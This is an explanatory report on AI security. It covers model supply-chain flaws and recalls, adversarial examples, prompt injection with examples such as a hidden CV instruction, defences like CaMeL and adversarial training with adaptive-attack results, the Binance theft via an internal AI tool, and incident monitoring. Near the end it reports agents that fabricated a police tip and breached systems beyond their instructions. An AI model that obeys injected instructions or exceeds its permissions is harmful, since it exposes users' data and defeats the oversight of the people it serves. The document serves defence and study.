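A flag from Protect AI can mean that a file contains code that runs on loading, that the model's architecture has a hidden branch, or that the model uses unsafe operations when it runs. None of these proves that somebody meant harm. Nguyen and colleagues call flagged models confirmed malicious in one place, but they also caution that their findings depend on how reliable the automatic labels are. They report no case of the sentiment model harming anyone. Since RE-MOAT found so few malicious files on Hugging Face, many of the 16,977 are probably ordinary models in an old format.

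Even a harmless pickle file is a weakness, because an intruder who takes over lxyuan's account could replace it. A program that always fetches the latest version and loads it without restrictions would then run the intruder's code. Each of the 449 repositories could be exposed this way, depending on how it loads the model.

To find out how many uses were unsafe, the researchers compared each model's reported flaw with the way programs loaded it. A pickle flaw, for example, counted only if the program opened the pickle with a function that could run its code. They identified 554 relevant uses across five software libraries, of which 553 met the conditions for the flaw. In 272 of these, the programmer had used a loading function that the researchers class as having no safeguard. In another 261, a safeguard existed, but the programmer had left it out or turned it off. The remaining 20 involved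 models with unsafe operations.

The risk is smaller than the figure of 553 out of 554 suggests. The researchers counted only uses they had already picked out as relevant, and they ran none of the programs. They also counted a PyTorch loading command as unsafe if it didn't mention the "weights only" mode, which is now the default, so some of the 261 are safe with an up-to-date version of PyTorch. The 48 uses in which a programmer had explicitly set trust_remote_code to "True" are stronger evidence of carelessness. None of the models in this part of the study had been flagged for a backdoor, so the comparison provides no evidence about hidden behaviour.

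The study found that warnings do not reach the people who need them. Hugging Face shows the flag on the model's page, but a programmer may have last visited that page two years ago or copied the model's name from a tutorial. For ordinary packages, tools such as GitHub's Dependabot compare a project's dependencies with published advisories and alert its owner. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent tool that responds when a program loads a flagged model.

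### Recalling a model

A recall has to reach everyone who uses the original model or anything made from it. One attempt has already failed for lack of records. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate this, because no software linked the dataset to the models and nobody had a full list of those models.

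The publisher of a flawed model can describe the problem but usually does not know who downloaded the files. A hub has download records, though people can download most public models without logging in. It also has a record of the parent models that uploaders have declared. The hub could use this to post a notice on the page of every declared descendant within minutes, but programs do not read web pages, so the notice would have the same weakness as the current flags.

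The best place for a warning is the software that downloads and loads models. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs written with many libraries, including Keras, TensorFlow and Diffusers, end up calling the same few Hugging Face functions. If these functions checked a public list of recalled models, one change would protect users of all those libraries. The check would have to run at download and each time a program loads a model, because many programs keep using a copy they saved long ago.

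Such a list needs much of what the LiteLLM advisory contains, including the exact versions affected, identified by hash so that renamed copies also match. It also needs the reason for the recall, which determines which descendants are affected. Malicious code in a pickle disappears if someone saves the weights as safetensors, although the computer that opened the pickle may already be compromised. A backdoor in the weights can survive that conversion, and in the experiments with programming agents, backdoors also survived fine-tuning. Illegal images in a dataset affect every model trained on it, whatever the file format.

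The notice should therefore record how each descendant was made and whether anyone has tested it. For ordinary software, a format called VEX already covers part of this by letting producers declare whether a known vulnerability affects their product. The producer of a fine-tuned model would often have to report that it is not yet known whether the model is affected.

Recalling a model should also require stronger evidence than flagging it. If the loading functions blocked all 16,977 models, they would break thousands of programs, mostly to prevent attacks that nobody has attempted, and programmers would soon turn the check off. The hub could block models with confirmed malicious code and show a warning for those that only use a risky format. Hugging Face is best placed to run the recall list because it controls both the hub and the shared functions, but an outside body should be able to add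 entries, since a hub's owner has commercial reasons not to recall a popular model.

The weakest part of any recall would be tracing which models were built from the flawed one. Uploaders declare parent models voluntarily, and Cesarano and Monperrus expect companies to resist fuller disclosure because their training methods may be trade secrets and admitting what data they used could bring lawsuits. They suggest signed statements that reveal a model's parents and little else, probably backed by contracts or regulation. No hub can trace a model that never leaves a company's own servers, so if the publisher withdrew the insurer's base model, the insurer would have to find its private adapter itself by looking up the base model's name in its bill of materials.

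## Why attacks through a model's inputs cannot simply be patched

An insurer could know every component of its chatbot and find no flaw in any of them, but a customer could still attack it without touching a file in the supply chain, because whatever customers type or upload enters the calculation that produces the answer. The flaw behind these attacks has no location, and a team cannot tell data from code, so the assumptions of the ordinary security routine do not hold.

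### Small changes that add up

The older kind of attack targets models that sort images or other numerical data into categories. Suppose the insurer also uses a classifier f to decide from a photograph x whether a damaged car is worth repairing. An adversarial example is an altered photograph x + d that gets a different answer:

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i.

Here dᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the photograph, and e is a limit small enough that a person would not notice the difference.

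The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. Let the average absolute weight be 0.05 and let the attacker change each pixel by 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

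change in score = 0.01 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀,₀₀₀|) = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5.

A photograph that scored −4 now scores +1. If the insurer writes off any car whose photograph scores above zero, the owner of a repairable car gets the price of a new one.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If the weights are all similar in size, randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.01 typically moves the score by about 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out. The attacker moves it a hundred times as far, so a classifier can pass every test on grainy photographs and still be easy to fool.

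No single weight is wrong, so an engineer cannot fix the problem by correcting one. Shrinking all the weights would weaken the attack but also make the classifier less sensitive to real damage. The engineer could add the doctored photograph to the training data with the right label, but the attacker can then work out a new change for the retrained model. Modern networks are not linear, but attackers can use much the same method to estimate how each input affects the output.

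### One channel for data and instructions

In prompt injection, the attacker can write whole sentences instead of relying on invisible changes. In a direct injection, the attacker types them to the model. A policyholder might tell the chatbot to ignore its operator's rule against discussing other people's claims. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in something the model will read later while working for someone else.

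In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The candidate has no access to the software and, unlike someone who poisons training data, has not changed the model.

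The same text can also work on many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it and follows its instructions. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without any action by the user, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

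David C thinks it is dangerous to see prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, as many programmers do, because SQL injection has a complete remedy. That remedy, the parameterised query, sends a website visitor's text to the database separately from the command. The database parses the command before it receives the text, so nothing the visitor writes can become part of the command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The markers that a chat template puts around the operator's instructions are also tokens in that sequence. Training teaches the model to treat the text that follows them as more important, but nothing enforces the boundary. David C therefore expects that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

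The article suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has special privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The insurer's chatbot would be one if it had permission to open every claim and a fraudster persuaded it to open one the fraudster isn't allowed to see. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whom it is acting for, but a language model can get that check wrong too.

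SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web already depended on databases that few sites had protected. Safe defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are repeating this pattern by building language models into most of their applications. This time there may be no clean fix to adopt afterwards.

### Making a model harder to fool

Adversarial training is the main defence for image classifiers. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average error on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every example:

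minimise over w the average of [ max over |dᵢ| ≤ e of Loss(f(x + d), y) ],

where y is the correct answer. At each step the developer attacks the current model and then trains it on the results. If the search for the worst change takes ten steps, training costs roughly ten times as much, and the finished model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

Training a model on attacks does not guarantee robustness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such training produces meaningful robustness only if the developer keeps generating new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack included. Training on a fixed set of old attacks soon fails.

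A certified bound does give a guarantee. In the linear example, no permitted change can move the score by more than 5, so a photograph that scores −6 is safe from every attack of that size, including those not yet invented. For a deep network, software can calculate the range of values each layer could produce and carry that range forward to the output. The ranges widen with each layer, and in a large network they often become too wide to prove anything. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the photograph and takes a majority vote. A small change cannot reverse a large enough majority, apart from a tiny chance of error due to sampling. The method can take thousands of runs for one photograph, and the noise reduces accuracy somewhat.

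Certified bounds are of little use against prompt injection because they require a limit on how much the input can change, and nobody can set a sensible limit for an email. The attacker can write as much as anyone else, and a single word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer.

Companies that use language models often add an input filter, a second and usually smaller model that blocks incoming text resembling an attack. It is easy to install and leaves the main model unchanged. But the filter is a model too, so an attacker can look for wording that fools both. It also blocks legitimate requests, such as a policyholder writing "please ignore my previous instructions and pay the garage directly." David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

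Developers can also train a model to rank instructions, so that the operator's outrank the user's and text in a document or web page has no authority. OpenAI does this with the help of GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models. This is adversarial training applied to text instead of images. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that the two sides learn together, with GPT-Red rewarded when an attack works and the defending models rewarded for resisting while still finishing their task.

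On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, and GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded in 0.05% of attempts. OpenAI found no loss of ability and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. The main drawback is the computing power required, since OpenAI trained GPT-Red on the scale of some of its largest post-training jobs.

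Training gives a model a strong tendency to obey the right instructions, but it doesn't limit how badly the model behaves when that tendency fails. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

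Because some injections will succeed, other designs restrict what the model can do afterwards. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes CaMeL as two language models with an ordinary program, the interpreter, between them.

Suppose a policyholder asks the chatbot to email them the total from a garage's repair estimate. The planner model receives this request but never the estimate. It writes a short plan in a restricted form of Python to open the estimate, extract the total, and send the total to the policyholder's registered address. The interpreter carries out the plan and is the only part of the system that can call tools. To extract the total, it passes the estimate to a quarantined model and stores the answer as a value.

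If the estimate contains a hidden instruction to email out other customers' claims, the quarantined model may well follow it. But the model can only return text to fill the place reserved for the total. The planner doesn't read that text, so the plan stays the same.

Even with the two models separated, the attacker still has some influence over the details of an action. If the policyholder had asked the chatbot to reply to the address printed on the estimate, a forged address would divert the email. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. The insurer's policy could forbid sending personal data to an address taken from an uploaded document.

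Clever wording cannot defeat this check, because neither the interpreter nor the policy is a language model. But the protection is only as good as the policy, and it covers the chatbot's actions rather than the accuracy of what it writes. A dishonest garage could still make the quarantined model report the wrong total, and the chatbot would send it to the right person.

CaMeL also makes the chatbot less flexible. Someone has to write rules for each tool, and a rule that blocks forged addresses also blocks genuine ones unless an employee approves them. The design can't handle requests such as a policyholder's "do whatever the garage's letter asks", because the plan would depend on text that the planner must not see. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that several features of Python, including its error handling, make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and prove where information can flow.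 *CaMeLoT* is intended to verify plans before they run.

A sandbox is a cruder defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if the sandbox permits outgoing email, a model following injected instructions can send confidential data in a plausible message. David C reports a simpler rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the insurer's chatbot could open only what a stranger was entitled to see while it was reading that stranger's attachment. The company would not need a second model, but the chatbot could not compare the attachment with confidential records in the same step.

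### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Apart from certified bounds and designs such as CaMeL, these defences have no proof behind them, so their effectiveness has to be measured. Developers often test them against a fixed set of known attacks. A defence can pass such a test because it was fitted to those attacks, and a real attacker who fails will try something else. A convincing test uses adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues trace this standard to an 1883 work by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs.

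For years, researchers published defences for image classifiers at leading conferences, and others broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In a single 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models then repeated the mistake, with worse testing than image classifier research had a decade earlier.

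Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers used automated attackers and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
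|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% against each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% against PIGuard, more than 90% against the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

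The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through 2% of attacks on a fixed test but 96% of adaptive ones. Judging by MELON's figures, keeping a defence's design secret seems to help a little. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

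The success rates are not comparable across defences because the researchers used each defence's original test, and those tests differed. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks had access to the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see. The study shows that a determined attacker could break these defences, but it does not estimate the resources needed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because they stop careless attackers. None of the 12 defences restricted the model's actions as CaMeL does, so the results are no evidence against that approach.

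Human attackers have since lost their lead to an automated attacker in at least one setting. OpenAI recreated a public indirect prompt injection contest and set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it had not trained on, while humans had succeeded in a small share of them. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red then attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. Developers who test only with human attackers may now be underestimating the danger.

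### One success in a hundred attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts gives an attacker an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries. If it stops 99.9%, the attacker needs about 690. That isn't many for someone who attacks AI agents by email. A thousand emails with a 1% success rate would hijack about ten agents.

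Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports tests from February 2026 in which a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. By the formula, at least one of 200 attempts should almost certainly have succeeded, but the actual rate was 78.6%. This is probably because scenarios differ, and repeating an attack doesn't help much in those where the model reliably resists. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

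An attacker who learns from each refusal can also do better than the formula predicts. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models, all now superseded, in which attackers either sent one message or adjusted their approach over a conversation. Moving from one message to a conversation raised the success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. The rate fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it dropped from 64.9% to 30.9%. A model's resistance to one message is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to a persistent attacker. These attacks came from the user, so the results are weak evidence about instructions hidden in documents.

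### Results from late 2026

Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 gives unusually detailed results. One set comes from the security company Gray Swan, which built a benchmark of indirect injections with government institutes in the UK and US. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

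The test uses a fixed set of recent attacks, and the score depends on which attacks it includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% for 15 attempts when Anthropic released it. In the September results, which cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the model's score is 4.8%.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on the test scenarios. Another test covered attacks on agents that use a web browser. Most tests compared the model alone with the model plus "probes", which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions. In the browser test, the protected model used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

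| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

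The two coding tests use the same 40 scenarios and differ only in the attacker. The difference in results is even greater for Opus 5 without probes, where attacks succeeded in 2.68% of attempts in the first test and 90.93% in the second. Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought Opus 5 was very hard to hijack.

Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker would not know the target's setup and would risk detection with every attempt. Anthropic's products also pass some requests that touch on cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks on "Fable 5.1" in the stronger test came through that model. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier that routes requests may have sent the most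 dangerous-looking attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. The distinction also matters less to a company that deploys the product, since it gets both models.

The browser result needs some caution too. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 would still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.3%. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

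Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol has a robustness of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, based on figures that OpenAI published on 7 October. The indirect figure matters more for agents that read other people's documents. If it is the chance of resisting a single attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. The security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against such attacks, but a successful attack is easier to demonstrate than the absence of one.

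### Containment or better training

David C argues that developers can reduce prompt injection but not remove it, and should therefore put their main effort into fixed rules that limit what a model can do. A company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what would most improve AI security. Permission systems for AI agents ranked third in importance and formal proofs of security properties ninth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that would profit from these recommendations.

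The case for better training is that a defence does not have to be perfect. Companies already accept spam filters that miss some fraudulent emails. If the insurer receives 50 malicious attachments a year and each has a 1% chance of hijacking the chatbot, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 39%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 5%, which the insurer might accept if the likely loss were small. Progress of that size looks possible, since the Gray Swan figure for 15 attempts fell from 6.5% to 1.0% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Better training also lets the chatbot handle requests that CaMeL would have to refuse.

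A low attack success rate measured today may not hold against next year's attackers. Opus 5's rate went from 2.68% to 90.93% with no change in the model. Newer models are also not always more robust. In the browser test without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 allowed 0.28% of attempts, about a tenth of Fable 5.1's rate. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

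The possible harm from an attack matters as much as how often attacks succeed. If a chatbot only answers questions about published policy documents, a successful injection can do little harm, and a well-trained model with a filter is probably enough. If the chatbot can open every claim and send email, one successful injection could expose thousands of people's data, and no success rate published so far is low enough to rely on alone. The insurer should restrict which claims the chatbot can open in each conversation and keep requiring an employee to approve emails that contain claim data.

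The two approaches are already converging in practice. Anthropic's best browser result came from combining a trained model with a check on its actions. That check is itself a learned classifier, so an attacker may be able to fool it, which is why David C prefers fixed rules. But fixed rules cannot stop a hijacked chatbot from giving a policyholder a false answer, and training is still the main protection against that.

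An attacker will usually need several tries, so David C also advises companies to log enough to notice the early attempts, potentially including everything the model reads and writes. A run of failed tool calls may be the first sign that someone is refining an attack.

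## Whether attacks on AI systems are rare or go unseen

Researchers have found many ways to attack AI systems, but few attacks by anyone else are publicly recorded. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) counted 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) counted 32 incidents, combining earlier reports with its own collection.

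Perhaps attackers seldom bother with AI systems. Or perhaps they attack often, and the victims do not notice or do not tell anyone. A count of incidents cannot settle this, because

known attacks = all attacks × share noticed × share made public.

Thirty-two known attacks could mean 64 real ones, half of which came to light, or 32,000, of which one in a thousand did.

### Cheaper ways in

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that attacks take time and money, so a real attacker will choose the working attack that takes the least of both. Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which are calculations that show how a small change to each input would affect a model's output. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

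They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check. The researchers examined these pages by hand to find out why. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

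Data from a working product is unusual in this field and deserves some weight. But this data covers one company for one month, and only the pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attack had fully succeeded, the detector would have labelled the page harmless with high confidence, and the page would not have been among the 9,000. The researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

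Some phishers in the phishing study got past an AI system without knowing anything about AI, so the study also does not show that criminals leave AI alone. In a 2021 contest to evade another phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Researchers normally measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, but that number is a poor measure of human effort, since the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last.

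Attackers may also lack the access that academic attacks require. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. About 37% said that outsiders could not query their model, and about 29% allowed at least 100 queries. Only 6.6% gave outsiders access to their training data, while most of the poisoning papers in the comparison assumed that an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of it. The researchers suggest that this small attack surface may help explain why so few incidents are known.

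That explanation has since become weaker. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed that an attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of the training data, and 48% of the participants fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, which gives attackers another route. The survey also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A chatbot like the insurer's, which answers anyone who visits the website, gives outsiders far more access than most of the systems in the survey.

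Some recorded attacks should perhaps not count. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from a collection kept by MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

The incidents of 2026 mostly fit the argument about cost. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter and the LiteLLM compromise used AI products to deliver ordinary password-stealing software and did not need to manipulate a model. There is little new evidence on gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues as its source that no case is known. It adds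 that outsiders can rarely query such a system or see its internal workings, but offers no new data on what attackers do.

Prompt injection is easier than attacks that require gradients or a copy of the model. An attacker only needs to write a few sentences in ordinary language and put them where the model will read them. This suggests that prompt injection will become common wherever a hijacked agent can reach something valuable. The poisoned chat templates that malspark found, which contained instructions for agents to download a script, may be an early example.

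### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking unit, and North Korea rejected the claim. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's first report on the theft, which describes months of preparation.

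In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software, to install an AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the exposed credentials. By then the attackers had identified the engineer's role and teammates.

In September the attackers posed as recruiters, interviewed another engineer and set a programming assignment that contained malware. According to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, the malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool, and Binance's endpoint security software did not detect it.

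On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices. ITPro and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) refer to the engineers' "wallets" rather than their devices. On one device the attackers found permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy their own container and ran a script in it that launched the theft. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* reports that 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets within four minutes.

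Ori Segal, chief executive of Cybore, considers the hijacked AI tool the new element. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Segal points out that the tampered installer, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions did not require a language model.

News accounts of the report do not explain how the attackers turned the tool against the engineers. The attackers may have tricked the model or sent it commands from a computer authorized to control it. The second method would have required no more skill with AI than the engineers had.

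The theft gives some support to both explanations for the short record. The attackers spent months on fake interviews and malware and used the AI tool for only one step, which fits the argument from cost. Binance also said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used similar methods, but that count includes only the attacks it noticed. Nobody could overlook the loss of $6.3 billion, and the investigation that followed uncovered the AI tool's role. If the attackers had quietly copied some customer records instead, the company might never have investigated.

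How to count the Binance theft is also unclear. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from a NIST workshop in May 2026, separates attacks on AI systems from harm that results from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. The Binance attackers compromised an AI tool and then misused it, so the theft could fit either category. An analyst could just as reasonably count the whole theft as fake recruitment.

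### What ordinary monitoring records

Companies use network monitoring to record which machines connect to each other and how much data they exchange. Endpoint monitoring records which programs start on a computer and which files they open, and identity monitoring records who logs in and which permissions they use. Suppose the insurer's chatbot follows the hidden instructions in the fraudster's attachment.

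| What happens | What the logs show | What the logs leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The attachment arrives | A document with no known malware | The instructions to the chatbot |
| The chatbot opens 40 claims | The chatbot's own account reading 40 records | Whose instructions it was following |
| The chatbot emails the claims | A message from the company's own mail server | That no employee or policyholder asked for it |
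| The supplier changes the model, and it now obeys more injected instructions | Normal traffic and response times | The change in behaviour |

The chatbot uses valid credentials throughout, so nothing in the logs looks like a break-in. Participants in the NIST workshop, which more than 400 people attended, described the same gap. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the workshop report, which NIST published in November, network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by an agent. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that the usual incident-response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

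The report collects informed opinion and does not measure how many attacks companies miss. Some of that opinion comes from people who sell security products. One speaker, whose abstract appears in NIST (2026), worked for Zenity, which sells such products for AI agents. The speaker told the workshop that the signs of an attack now appear in the model's "reasoning layer", and the participants' recommendation to record activity in that layer uses much the same language.

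The gap is also easy to exaggerate. If a chatbot that normally opens one claim per conversation suddenly opens 40, the change stands out in the claims database's log, and an engineer can set an alarm for it without knowing anything about the model's reasoning. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga similarly recommends learning what each agent normally does in the systems it acts on, keeping the records where the agent cannot alter them, and checking the agent's own account of its actions. Mitiga also has a commercial interest, but the advice is sound, because an injected instruction can change what a model writes about its reasoning, while the chatbot has no access to the database's log.

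CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends collecting prompts, content filter results and records of tool use, and watching for known jailbreak patterns and signs of data theft. Together with the database's log, these measures would let an investigator connect the attachment to the 40 claims. They would not help much with a false answer that looks like an ordinary mistake.

The TechRadar article gives some idea of how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. The last two delays include the time the companies took to investigate and disclose the breaches. All of these agents exceeded their instructions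 during testing or internal use, without being attacked by outsiders, so the cases are evidence about detection rather than the frequency of criminal attacks. Most other companies would probably be no better at detecting such incidents, since these companies built the models themselves.

### Cutting off a hijacked agent

Security teams disconnect a laptop when they find malware on it, and the same response makes sense for a server that has installed a malicious package. It may not be enough for an AI agent, which acts through keys, tokens and accounts that other systems accept and that may keep working after the agent's machine is offline. If a fraudster has copied a chatbot's email token, disconnecting the chatbot's server does not stop the fraudster from using it. If a supplier hosts an insurer's agent, the insurer has no machine to disconnect.

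The workshop participants therefore want responders to restrict what an agent is permitted to do, as well as isolate the system it runs on. In the insurer's case, this means cancelling the chatbot's access to claims and email, along with any access it has passed to other agents. The Binance theft shows how a permission can remain usable after a shutdown. Fakti reports that the attackers used a feature of the Ethereum network to keep moving funds after the exchange had halted withdrawals.

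In slides for the workshop, the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (2026) warned that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use. Responders then cannot tell how far an attacker could get, what they need to revoke, or what else revoking it would break. For example, if the insurer's payment system shares a key with the chatbot, revoking that key also stops payments.

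CoSAI's framework includes disabling an agent's tools, replacing leaked keys and restoring an earlier version of the model. Restoring an earlier version helps if someone has tampered with the model, but not if the attack was a prompt injection, which leaves the weights unchanged. The fraudster's attachment would still be in the claim file, and the restored chatbot could follow its instructions again. The insurer would have to find and remove the text everywhere the chatbot might read it, including any notes the chatbot keeps between conversations.

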